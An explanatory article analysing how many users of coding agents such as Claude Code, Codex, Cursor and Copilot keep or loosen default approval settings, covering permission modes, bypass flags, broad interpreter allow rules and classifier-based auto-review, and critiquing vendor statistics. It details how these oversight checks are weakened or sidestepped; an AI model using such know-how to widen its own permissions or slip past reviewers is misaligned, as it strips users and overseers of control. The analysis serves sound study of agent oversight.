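# How many users of AI agents keep or override the default approval settings

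## What are approval settings, and what counts as keeping or overriding the default?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using the result of each action to choose the next. Coding agents read source code, edit files and run commands on a programmer's own computer through a shell, the text interface for operating a machine. The main products are Anthropic's Claude Code; OpenAI's Codex; Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; and GitHub Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's editor VS Code and from the command line.

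Commands can delete files or send private data elsewhere, so each of these products has a rule for which actions the agent takes immediately and which must wait for a person. When an action has to wait, the user sees an approval prompt, a request to accept or reject it. The default approval setting is the rule that applies if the user changes nothing. Users can loosen it in at least six ways, and a change made in one way often leaves no trace in the others, so counting the users who have loosened it takes some care.

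### When a prompt appears

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test in Manual mode, where it stops for approval before most actions that change something. The agent opens the test and the code behind it without a prompt, because Manual mode lets it read files in the working folder and run read-only commands such as `grep`. When it tries to run the tests with `npm test`, the session stops and a prompt appears. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands beginning with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions; and no.

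Answering yes to a prompt approves a command for one run. Choosing "Don't ask again" saves an allow rule, which lets one command or a family of commands run without a prompt. The rule also applies in later sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's folder under version control). Answering no stops the agent unless the user types a comment, in which case the agent continues with the comment as the reason for the refusal.

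The agent then edits the faulty file, which triggers a second prompt. For edits, "don't ask again" lasts only until the session ends. Finally, the agent reruns the tests. A user who answered a plain "yes" each time has seen three prompts. A user who chose "don't ask again" at the first prompt has seen two, and will see only the edit prompt if the same problem comes back tomorrow.

Real tasks can bring many more stops. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), a tester using Copilot's default setting counted nine in one early test and thirteen in another.

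Codex might fix the same test without asking for approval. Its default relies on a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default edits files and runs commands inside the project folder on its own, with the network switched off, and asks only when it needs to go beyond that, for instance to download a package. Keeping the default therefore means far fewer interruptions in Codex than in Claude Code's Manual mode.

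### The permission modes

A permission mode is a named setting that controls which actions run without a prompt throughout a session. The names vary, but the modes fall into four kinds.

The strictest setting requires approval for every action beyond reading. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close. Cursor withdrew its Ask Every Time mode for new users in May 2026. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends an empty allowlist for the same effect.

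An accept-edits mode lets the agent edit files in the working folder without asking, but the agent must still ask before running most commands. In Claude Code, the mode also allows common file commands inside that folder, including `mv` and `rm`, without a prompt. The user reviews the changes afterwards instead of approving each one.

Under automated review, a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. How much it reviews depends on the product. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Claude Code's auto mode, reads and most edits in the working folder go ahead without review, saved rules settle some other actions, and a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) judges the rest. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Cursor's Auto-review runs shell commands in a sandbox where it can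 and sends most of the rest to a classifier. Codex's version is narrower because the reviewing model sees only requests that would otherwise have prompted the user, such as a request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

In a bypass mode, the agent acts without approval prompts or an automated reviewer. Developers often call this "YOLO mode", and Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) lists the switch for it in each of the main tools. Even in this mode, Claude Code does not automatically approve an attempt to delete a critical folder, and according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, Copilot's Bypass Approvals level still waits when the agent has a question only the user can answer.

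In Codex, this last kind covers two cases, because prompts and the sandbox have separate settings. A user can turn off every prompt but keep the sandbox, so the agent never asks for approval but still cannot write outside the project. OpenAI uses the term "full access" only when both prompts and the sandbox are off. A count of Codex users who see no prompts would combine the two groups, though they face very different risks.

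The table lists the approval modes and starting points that Anthropic and Cursor documented in November 2026, OpenAI in June and September, and GitHub (2026) in April.

| Product | Asks the user | Accepts edits | Automated review | Bypass | Start if the user changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | acceptEdits | auto | bypassPermissions | auto in terminal and VS Code sessions (version 2.1.283 onwards); Manual in scripted runs |
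| Codex | Ask for approval; read-only | Part of Ask for approval, inside the project folder | Auto-review | Full access | Ask for approval in a folder under version control; read-only elsewhere |
| Cursor | Allowlist | No separate mode | Auto-review | Run Everything | Auto-review, the "recommended default" |
| Copilot in VS Code | Default Approvals | No separate level | None among the three levels announced | Bypass Approvals; Autopilot (preview) | Default Approvals |

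The names of approval settings can mislead anyone comparing figures. OpenAI's June documentation uses "Auto" for the preset in which a person still answers the prompts, whereas Anthropic's "auto" means that a model answers them. By September, OpenAI's *Permission modes* was using "Ask for approval" for the preset in which a person answers. In Claude Code's settings files, the value for Manual mode is `default`, because Manual used to be the default. Since Anthropic switched most sessions to automated review in the second half of 2026, a file that contains `"defaultMode": "default"` overrides the default in favor of closer supervision.

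### The ways to loosen a setting

A user can end up with fewer prompts by any of these routes:

- A mode for one session. The user starts Claude Code with a flag such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, presses Shift+Tab to change mode midway, or picks a level from the menu in Copilot's chat box. None of these needs an entry in a settings file.
- A saved default mode. Claude Code keeps it in a personal settings file, Codex in `config.toml`, and VS Code under `chat.permissions.default`, which according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* fixes the level for new sessions.
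- An allow rule that the user writes, such as `Bash(npm run *)`, which lets Claude Code run any of a project's npm scripts.
- The "don't ask again" button, which writes an allow rule for the user. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* notes that one click on a compound command can save up to five rules.
- A file that comes with the repository. A project's authors can check a settings file in beside the code, and everyone who copies the project receives it. Claude Code applies allow rules from such a file only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them, and ignores the file if it sets auto or bypass as the starting mode. Cursor merges a project's instructions to its reviewer with the user's own.
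- Managed settings, which an employer's administrator fixes for all its users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees in this way.

Administrators can also use managed settings to make approval stricter. Anthropic provides a key that blocks bypass mode, and GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a key of the same name that enterprise administrators can use for Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code. Users under such a policy have to keep their prompts, so a figure that includes them is weak evidence of what people prefer.

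A user's saved mode may also not be one they chose. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Run mode not respected*, a user described steps by which accepting a single command switched the global setting from Allowlist to Auto-review, because the prompt included a pre-ticked box for enabling Auto-review. A reply in another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, explained how to set the mode back and said that unticking the box once stops Cursor from ticking it again. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often this happens. Still, Cursor's records would presumably count such a user as having left Allowlist, even if the user didn't mean to.

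Flags also go out of date, which matters to anyone searching files or scripts for them. Vaughan (2026) reported in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that Codex had removed its `--full-auto` flag, which had run commands in the sandbox without an approval step. Docker's list, published a few days later, still gives that flag as Codex's switch for YOLO mode.

### Default mode, few prompts

The mode alone is a poor guide to how often a person sees a prompt. The programmer with the failing test might stay in Manual mode but add three allow rules over some weeks: `Bash(npm *)`, `Bash(git *)` and `Bash(python *)`. The status bar would still read "manual mode on", but the agent could now install packages, commit code and run any Python program without asking. On an ordinary project, that may leave little besides file edits to approve.

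The Python entry is an interpreter rule, which allows a program that can itself run any code. Claude Code checks the rule against the text of the command, and anything after the word `python` matches. One line of Python can delete a folder or upload its contents, so the rule permits almost anything. Anthropic's August 2026 post describes rules for Python or Node (which runs JavaScript) as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command. OpenAI gives similar advice for Codex, preferring narrow rules such as one for `cargo test` because a rule for all of `python` often removes the boundary that its reviewer is meant to guard. Rules for tools that launch other programs have the same problem. In Anthropic's example, a rule for `devbox run *` also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder.

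A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts in Manual mode. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, most sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt unless the user changes that option. This user sees fewer prompts but has a technical limit on what those commands can do, which the user with the Python rule lacks.

What a rule does depends on the mode. Claude Code sets broad rules aside when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode, because everything runs anyway. An interpreter rule in a settings file therefore shows what the agent could do without asking in Manual or accept-edits mode, but not whether the owner has used either mode recently.

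It seems reasonable to count users as keeping an ask-every-time default if they have neither left that mode nor added a rule so broad that it defeats the mode's purpose. A narrow rule for `npm test` hardly counts as an override, since the default prompt offers it as an option. The cutoff between that rule and a broader one such as `Bash(npm *)` is a matter of judgement, and published figures are based on different cutoffs.

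### What a figure counts

A percentage about approval settings may be a share of users, sessions, settings files or single actions. Anthropic's August post uses two of these units in one sentence, giving the share of users who "have used" bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" and the share of sessions that "start in" bypass mode.

"Have used" refers to an ever-use share, the share of users who have used a setting at least once. Someone who tried bypass mode for an afternoon in March and went straight back still counts in November. Within a fixed group of users, this share cannot fall, even if everyone has returned to the default. A current share counts only those who use the setting now. A count of sessions that "start in" bypass mode includes those that later switch to Manual mode but excludes those that open in Manual mode and switch to bypass after five minutes.

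Counting settings files misses changes made with a flag or the keyboard, and one person may have several files, some written by someone else. Counting single actions gives the most weight to the longest sessions. A rate of approval per prompt also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. Once the programmer has saved the rule for `npm test`, for example, the test runs are no longer counted.

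A mode's share of users can differ greatly from its share of sessions. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 10 each run 20 sessions a week, all in bypass mode, and the other 90 each run 2 in the default mode. Bypass mode then accounts for 10% of users but about 53% of sessions (200 of 380).

Three more invented details widen the range of percentages that describe the same 100 people in the same week. If 30 of the 90 once tried bypass mode and gave it up, the ever-use share is 40%. If 8 of the 10 heavy users turn on bypass mode with a flag and only 2 have saved it in their settings, a search of everyone's settings files finds it for 2% of users. If a bypass session contains 100 actions and a default session contains 30, about 79% of all actions (20,000 of 25,400) take place in bypass mode.

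The user share and the session share differ only because one group uses the product more than the other. If the ten users had run two sessions a week like everyone else, both figures would be 10%.

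## What share of users and sessions run with looser settings, according to the vendors?

Of the companies behind the main coding agents, only Anthropic appears to have published figures on how many of its users loosen their approval settings. The figures describe Claude Code in June 2026, when sessions started in Manual mode unless someone had changed the setting. Anthropic included them in its August post announcing that auto mode would become the default:

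- 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and "another 43%" had interpreter rules, such as one for every Python command.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These percentages have different bases. Anthropic counts allow rules among "active CLI users" (people who use the command-line version), but gives the 62% as a share of "users" and the 25% as a share of sessions. It doesn't define "active". If one session in a month is enough, the group includes many people who tried the program briefly and never touched its settings. A stricter definition would leave mostly regular users, who have had more time and reason to change the settings.

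### Sessions that start in bypass mode

The 25% figure, the clearest of the four, means that in a quarter of interactive sessions, Claude Code could act from the start without approval prompts or an automated reviewer. It excludes runs launched by a script, since interactive sessions have a person at the keyboard.

The figure counts only the mode a session starts in, so it leaves out any switch during the session. It also leaves out people who stay in Manual mode with a rule that allows every shell command, or who use accept-edits mode or auto mode, which users could already turn on themselves in June. The share of sessions with any looser setting must therefore have been higher than 25%, though Anthropic doesn't report it.

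The count also does not distinguish between sessions on a programmer's main laptop and sessions inside a container (a disposable, isolated environment), where a bad command does much less damage.

Bypass mode's 25% share of sessions isn't enough to work out what share of users choose it, because that also depends on how many sessions they run and how many of those they start in bypass mode. If bypass users start every session in that mode and run as many sessions as everyone else, they make up 25% of users. If they run three times as many, still all in bypass mode, they make up 10%. If they run an average number of sessions and start half of them in bypass mode, they make up 50%.

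Heavy users probably also run looser settings, which supports the lower estimates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that roughly 20% of newer users' sessions ran without any manual approval, compared with over 40% for users who had run 750 sessions.

### Bypass mode or one click

The 62% includes both users who chose bypass mode and users who clicked "don't ask again", who may have removed only the prompt for `npm test`. Anthropic doesn't say how many did each. A quarter of sessions start in bypass mode, so bypass users are unlikely to be a tiny part of the group, but most of the 62% could be people who only ever clicked "don't ask again".

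The 62% also includes people who had tried looser settings but had since gone back to approving every command, so it overstates how many were using them in June. It is a better measure of how many had ever found the prompts annoying enough to remove at least one, and most users had.

### Allow rules

Anthropic took the 49.5% from settings files, where a rule stays until someone deletes it. The word "manually" suggests Anthropic counted only rules users wrote themselves, and Anthropic mentions clicks on "don't ask again" separately, as "beyond allow-rules". But a click also writes an allow rule, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it told the two apart. If some of the 49.5% got their rules by clicking, they are also counted in the 62%.

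The breakdown into 5% and "another 43%" is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say whether these are shares of all active command-line users or of the 49.5% who had a rule. The table shows a large difference between the two readings. All its figures are shares of active command-line users, and the last column comes from multiplying the published percentages by 49.5%.

| Broadest rule the user had created | If 5% and 43% are shares of all active users | If 5% and 43% are shares of users with a rule |
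|---|---|---|
| Any shell command | 5% | about 2.5% |
| Interpreter rule | 43% | about 21% |
| Either of these | 48% | about 24% |
| Only narrower rules | 1.5% | about 26% |
| No manually created rule | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The sentence reads more naturally as giving shares of all users, since "active CLI users" is the only group it mentions. The two shares also add up to 48%, close enough to 49.5% to look like a breakdown of it. But then about 97% of the people who wrote a rule would have written one that permits almost anything, and only 1.5% of users would have kept to narrow rules such as `Bash(npm run *)`. That seems surprisingly few, unless Anthropic's category of interpreter rules includes much more than its two examples, Python and Node.

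If the percentages are shares of users with a rule, about half of those users had a very broad one, which is easier to believe. The wording is ambiguous, so the safest estimate is that between 24% and 48% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run practically any code.

Users with such a rule still see some prompts. In Manual mode, for example, an agent will ask before running `git push` if the user's only rule is for Python. But these users have given up the protection that the prompts offer against a harmful command.

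### How many users changed nothing

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of users who left everything as it was, but its figures put limits on it. If 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again", then 38% had done neither. Some of those 38% may have written an allow rule by hand, in which case they had changed something after all. How many did so depends on the overlap between the 62% and the 49.5%:

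- If everyone who wrote a rule had also used bypass mode or clicked the button, the full 38% had changed nothing.
- If the overlap was as small as possible, nobody had changed nothing. The two shares add up to 111.5%, so at least 11.5% of users must belong to both groups, and with exactly that overlap the groups cover everyone.
- If writing a rule had no connection with the other two choices, about 19% had changed nothing (50.5% of the 38%).

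People who loosen one setting are probably more likely to loosen another, so the true share is more likely to be between 19% and 38% than below 19%. If Anthropic's count of manually created rules includes some that came from clicks, the overlap is larger and the share is closer to 38%.

This calculation assumes that "users" and "active CLI users" are the same people. Claude Code also runs inside editors and as a desktop app, so the subtraction is invalid if the 62% includes people who use only those versions.

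Some people who had done none of the three things still had looser settings, because they had switched to accept-edits mode or auto mode. Anthropic's four figures don't count those switches. So at most 38% were using Claude Code entirely on its default settings, and the real share was probably lower.

Users with only narrow rules could instead be counted as keeping the default, so that overriding it means leaving Manual mode or adding a very broad rule. Based on the broad rules alone, at most 52% of users then keep the default if 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, or at most 76% if they are shares of users with a rule. The actual share could be lower, because both limits assume that everyone who had left Manual mode also had a broad rule. To narrow them, Anthropic would have to publish how many people currently use each mode and how many of those in Manual mode have no broad rule.

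### Why Anthropic published these figures

Anthropic presented the figures while arguing for replacing manual approval with automated review, on the grounds that asking users no longer protects them much and a classifier would do better. The figures come directly after the statement that users approve 97% of prompts, and before an experiment in which paid testers missed most dangerous commands. The company may well be right, but it had a reason to choose numbers that make the old default look widely abandoned.

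The choice affects some of the figures more than others. The 25% is a simple count, and it reflects poorly on a company that sells its products partly on safety, so there is little reason to suspect that it is too high. The 62% is high largely because it combines bypass mode with a button that many users click casually. The 48% or 24% figure depends on which programs Anthropic treats as interpreters. Anthropic left out the figures that would have helped someone defend manual approval, such as the share of users who had stayed in Manual mode with only narrow rules.

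In its February study, Anthropic saw the rise in automatic approval among experienced users as a sign of growing trust. These users also interrupted the agent more often, so Anthropic concluded that they weren't necessarily giving up oversight. By August, however, it was citing broad allow rules as evidence that manual review had become a habit. Each explanation could be true of some users, and the settings data don't show whether a person wrote a Python rule out of well-founded confidence or irritation.

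Nobody outside Anthropic can check its settings figures. The company gives no user counts for them, doesn't define an active user and doesn't describe how it classified the rules. Researchers can count the settings files that people publish online, but those belong to a small and probably unusual group. The Next Web, a technology news site, noted that every statistic in an OpenAI usage paper came from a company with a financial interest in the product, and the same caution applies to Anthropic's figures.

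### Agents that other companies build

Claude Code is one product, and nearly all its users write software. The February study gives a broader but much less direct view, because it also covers agents that Anthropic's customers build themselves using its public API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. Anthropic can't reliably link those requests into sessions, so it analyzed individual tool calls, in which a model asks to use a tool, for instance to run code or send a message.

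The sample contained 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had its model Claude read each call, along with the instructions and conversation that led up to it, and judge how much oversight there was. According to Anthropic, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of calls, a human appeared to be in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

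The 80% and 73% figures don't measure how many people kept a default setting. A developer who builds an agent on the API decides whether it has an approval prompt, and the person who uses the finished agent may have no setting to change. The 80% also includes agents that never ask for approval. For example, an agent that can only read from one database would count as having a safeguard because its permissions are restricted.

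"In the loop in some way" is just as broad. A programmer who types each instruction and lets the agent carry it out without approval prompts could plausibly count as involved. Anthropic checked some of Claude's judgements by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. One cause was text that a person had written but the agent was only processing, such as a post it had to moderate.

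For that reason, Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. In a footnote, it also calls the 80% an upper bound on tool calls with direct human oversight, although the main text uses that number for safeguards of every kind. If the 73% is too high, more than 27% of the calls had no human involved at the time. A person may still have checked some of those results later, but Anthropic can't see what its customers do with an agent's output.

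Human involvement was also less common for harder tasks, appearing in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, like editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, like writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who allow agents more independence.

Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so an agent that makes 500 calls to finish a job has 100 times as many chances to appear in the sample as one that makes five. If long tasks receive less supervision, the percentages for tool calls understate the share of deployments that have a person involved. Anthropic also couldn't separate real work from tests, and it believes that many of the most alarming actions in the data, such as apparent thefts of information, were evaluations.

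Despite these weaknesses, the API sample is the main evidence here that covers work other than programming, since software engineering made up only about half of the calls. Anthropic gives the 80% and 73% figures only for all calls combined, so the sample doesn't show whether people supervise agents in customer service or finance more closely than coding agents. The June figures don't show this either. In October, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, it said the data in its August post were specific to Claude Code.

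### What the other vendors have published

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex's default setting frustrates people because mundane network requests and simple Python scripts have to wait for approval. Some users respond by switching to Full Access, which turns off both the prompts and the sandbox. Others write rules that let whole families of commands run outside the sandbox. The paper doesn't give the share of users who do either.

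The closest they come is a remark about traffic inside the company, where "a sizable minority of users" allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had created a rule that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which let the agent start another Codex session in YOLO mode. This supports Anthropic's finding on interpreter rules in that the habit also exists outside Claude Code, even among employees of a company that builds these agents. But "a sizable minority" could mean either 21% or 43%, so it doesn't help to choose between the two interpretations of Anthropic's figure.

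Trębacz and colleagues report that by the end of April, most of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app came from Auto-review, a permission mode. Most staff may not have used that mode, because a few people account for a large part of agent use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage, found that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of agent work a day by using several agents at once. If the heaviest users preferred Auto-review, they could produce most of the tokens while most of their colleagues used something else.

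OpenAI's employees can't freely choose their settings either. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes part of the configuration that the company applies to its own staff. The configuration permits only the read-only sandbox and the one that limits changes to approved folders, and users can't override it, so Full Access isn't available wherever it applies. OpenAI's internal data therefore can't show how many people would choose Full Access if it were allowed, which is the number that matters for its claim about frustrated users.

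OpenAI could measure much more than it has published. Codex can export logs that include approval decisions, and OpenAI uses such logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts its own staff. Customers can collect the same logs, so a large employer could work out how often its developers reject a request. The main text of the study by Johnston and colleagues has detailed figures on who uses Codex and for what, but no breakdown by approval setting.

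More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point in a week. In an ask-every-time mode, they would have to answer prompts from every agent, so they have a stronger reason to loosen their settings. Johnston and colleagues don't examine whether these users actually do so.

Cursor has published one figure that bears on approvals. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Haugland (2026) reported in February that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with Cursor's sandbox. Commands inside the sandbox don't need approval, and sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than others. But Cursor had introduced the sandbox gradually over the preceding three months, so the one-third may reflect the progress of the rollout as much as users' preferences. Haugland also doesn't separate the remaining requests into those from users who approved each command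 and those from users who let everything run.

Cursor later published a release note, *Auto-review Run Mode*, that explains how the new mode decides which actions go ahead, but not how many people use it. The company's Insights page has detailed usage data, updated in November, but doesn't break it down by run mode. According to that page, the top 10% of users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, so a mode's share of activity could be very different from its share of users.

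A share by run mode would also leave out file edits. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, started by Akrm_Al-Hakimi, the setting then called Auto-Run covered only terminal commands and calls to tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to other software. The agent changes files directly, and the user accepts or rejects the changes afterwards. So a Cursor user who chose to approve every command still let the agent edit files without asking first, while a Claude Code user in Manual mode did not.

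The largest body of data on GitHub Copilot comes from *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, in which Liu, Qiu and colleagues analyzed a sample of activity from June 2026 covering 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. The abstract covers the workload that agents place on computer systems but not approval levels. The sessions were long, averaging about 59 model requests each (761 million in total). Many of those steps would never trigger an approval prompt, but there are so many that the difference between Default Approvals and Bypass Approvals could be considerable.

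Neither GitHub's announcement of the three Copilot levels nor a report by Techzine, another technology news site, gives the number of users who chose Autopilot. Techzine reported that version 1.124 of VS Code "enables Autopilot by default for all users". The change appears to have made Autopilot available to everyone rather than making everyone's agent run without approval, as Techzine adds that individual users still set their own default level.

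These gaps cover a large part of the market. In a survey by JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, 21% of developers used GitHub Copilot and 16% used Codex in May–July 2026. Anthropic's percentages can't stand in for the missing ones, because Codex starts with a sandbox that lets most commands run without a prompt, so its users have less reason to change the default than Claude Code users did in June.

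Codex users were also newer on average, since JetBrains found that only 3% of developers were using Codex in January. Claude Code users tend to loosen their settings as they gain experience. If Codex users do the same, a count from the middle of 2026 would have included many who had not yet loosened theirs.

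## How fast is that share growing?

Settings can loosen in two ways. Individual users may loosen them with experience, for example by answering every prompt in the first week and turning most prompts off by the third month. The whole user base may also loosen from one month to the next, for example because models improve or newcomers copy their colleagues' settings. If a product gains beginners quickly enough, the overall share of users with loose settings can stay flat while every individual loosens theirs. Anthropic has published a curve for the change with experience and a single growth rate for the change over calendar time.

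### Experience and automatic approval

In a study published on February 18, 2026, Anthropic found that people use what it calls full auto-approve more as they gain experience with Claude Code. The share of sessions using it rises from roughly 20% among people who have run fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. The data cover all interactive Claude Code sessions of people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

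Anthropic smoothed the curve with LOWESS, which estimates each point from the nearest 15% of the data and gives the closest observations the most weight. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so the step from 10 to 100 sessions is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. The session count doubles a little under four times between 50 and 750. If the share rises evenly along that axis, it grows by about five percentage points per doubling, and by as much between 50 and 100 sessions as between 400 and 800.

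Anthropic's post describes full auto-approve as letting Claude run "without any manual approval". That wording fits two measures. One would count sessions in which the user had switched prompts off, for instance with bypass mode. The other would count any session in which the user approved nothing by hand, including a Manual mode session in which the agent only read files. Such sessions may be common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that 14% were for planning or exploring.

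If Anthropic used the broader measure, part of the 20% among new users would come from people who had changed nothing. The rise would also be less striking, because a user who had clicked "don't ask again" on a dozen routine commands would gradually have more sessions without an approval prompt.

### Did the same people change?

Anthropic says the gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". However, the chart doesn't follow one group of people, because its most experienced users are only a small selection of those who started. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes the change in individual users sound more certain than Anthropic does, reporting that new users auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that after roughly 750 sessions "that number climbs past 40 percent".

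Someone who signed up on September 19 and reached 750 sessions by publication on February 18, 152 days later, averaged about five sessions a day. Someone who joined on December 1 would have needed more than nine a day. A person who ran one session a day from September 19 had only about 150 by publication, which is far from the right end of the chart.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a piece on Anthropic's site, describes one such user, an engineer on the AI developer tools team at the software company Gusto who had started 2,425 sessions between December and August, roughly ten a day. At that rate, he would have passed 750 sessions in about eleven weeks. Since his job is to introduce AI tools, he may well have been more willing than most users to let an agent run unattended from his first week.

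Heavy users of this kind could produce the whole curve without anyone changing their behavior. Suppose 80 of 100 users are casual users who auto-approve 15% of their sessions and stop before their 200th. The other 20 are heavy users who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day. At the tenth session all 100 are still active, and the average is 20% (80 × 15% + 20 × 40%, divided by 100). At the 750th session only the heavy users are left, and the average is 40%.

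The effect of experience is also hard to separate from the effect of date. To reach 750 sessions by the end of October, a person would have needed about 18 sessions a day, so nearly all the sessions at the right end of the curve took place in the winter, whereas beginners' sessions are spread over the whole period. If everyone loosened their settings in January because models had improved, the curve would slope upward even if experience had no effect.

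The curve's smoothness is also weak evidence that trust grows slowly. One person may go from manually approving every action to auto-approving all of them in an afternoon. When thousands of people switch at different points, the average rises gradually, and LOWESS smooths out most of the remaining bumps.

Anthropic also suggests that part of the rise may come from users configuring Claude Code to match their preference for a more independent agent, since its defaults at the time required them to approve each action. On this chart, a user who disliked prompts from the start but took three weeks to find the setting would look like someone who had learned to trust the agent.

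Some users certainly loosened their approval settings, since about half of active command-line users in June had written an allow rule and new users normally start without one. It is unclear how much of the doubling from 20% to over 40% comes from people changing their behavior, and how much from the curve leaving out those who use the product less.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes the same difficulty in research on the company's chat product. Conversations of people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than everyone else's. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 with controls for the model, the type of use and the country. The report warns that early adopters may differ from later ones and that people who gave up no longer appear in the data.

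The longer-standing chat users were also much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction, and more likely to work through it with Claude. Delegating a task in chat differs from letting an agent run commands, so this doesn't contradict the February curve, but it makes it harder to assume that experience always leads people to hand over more.

Claude Code data from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* illustrate how much controls can matter. Anthropic had a model rate each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with a raw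 difference of 140%. Expertise in a task isn't the same as tenure, and the two calculations aren't exactly comparable, but a large part of the raw gap seems to come from who the experts are and what they work on.

Following the same users over time would do much better at separating selection from changes in behavior. Anthropic could take everyone who reached 750 sessions and look at their first 50. If they were already at 40%, the curve reflects which users stay and use it most. If they began at 20%, they loosened their approval settings over time. Anthropic says it can link a Claude Code user's requests across sessions, so the comparison looks feasible, but the February post doesn't include it.

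*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares each person's earlier and later reviews for 400 people who review code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Individually, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

A tenure curve would not have shown the 28%. Some of the individual changes must be due to chance, since a reviewer with 17 reviews has only eight or nine in each half, and one different decision moves the rate by about 12 points. But chance alone would lower about as many people's rates as it raised. The data cover finished code, not permission prompts, and the agents' work may have improved over the same period, so the result can't be applied to Claude Code. Still, it suggests that a similar count there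 would show a sizable group who tightened their settings.

### The growth of allow rules

There is only one published rate of growth over calendar time. In its August post, Anthropic gives the June figures for allow rules and adds that this share "is growing roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks".

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether it means the 49.5% with any allow rule or the 43% with an interpreter rule, which appears closer to the phrase. If the 49.5% is growing, many of the new rules may be harmless ones for `npm test`, but growth in the 43% would mean that more users are letting the agent run almost any code. And if that 43% is a share of the users who had a rule, it could rise without anyone else creating one.

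Anthropic also doesn't say over what period it measured the rate. The odd unit may mean it compared two counts taken five weeks apart. If so, outsiders can't tell whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

A single growth rate is not enough to predict the share far ahead. If the rate applied to the 49.5% and stayed at one percentage point a week, the share would reach 75% after about 25 weeks and pass 100% within a year, which is impossible. Growth has to slow at some point because fewer and fewer people are left to convert.

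A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, includes that slowdown. Its growth is proportional to both the share *p* that has already changed and the share that hasn't, so the weekly increase is *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). An increase of one point a week at 49.5% requires an *r* of about 0.04. The share then reaches 75% after about 28 weeks and 90% after about 55. The curve adds few weeks at first because it is steepest at 50% and nearly straight around that point.

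The share may not approach 100%, however, because some people work under managed settings and others use the product too rarely to bother with rules. The last column of the table assumes that a quarter of users will never write a rule.

| Weeks after the June count | Straight line | Logistic curve toward 100% | Logistic curve toward 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 13 | 62.5% | 62% | 61% |
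| 26 | 75.5% | 73% | 68% |
| 52 | 101.5% (impossible) | 89% | 73% |

The projections differ by about two points after three months, but the two logistic curves are 16 points apart after a year. The current growth rate, even if measured accurately, therefore can't be used to predict where the share will settle.

The curves probably can't be tested, because Anthropic began making automated review the default in August. Users who see fewer prompts have less reason to write allow rules, so later counts wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones. Anthropic updated the post on October 22 with news about the rollout but kept the June figures, and no later count of allow rules appears to be public. The projections therefore describe what might have happened under the old default.

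### Why February and June don't make a trend

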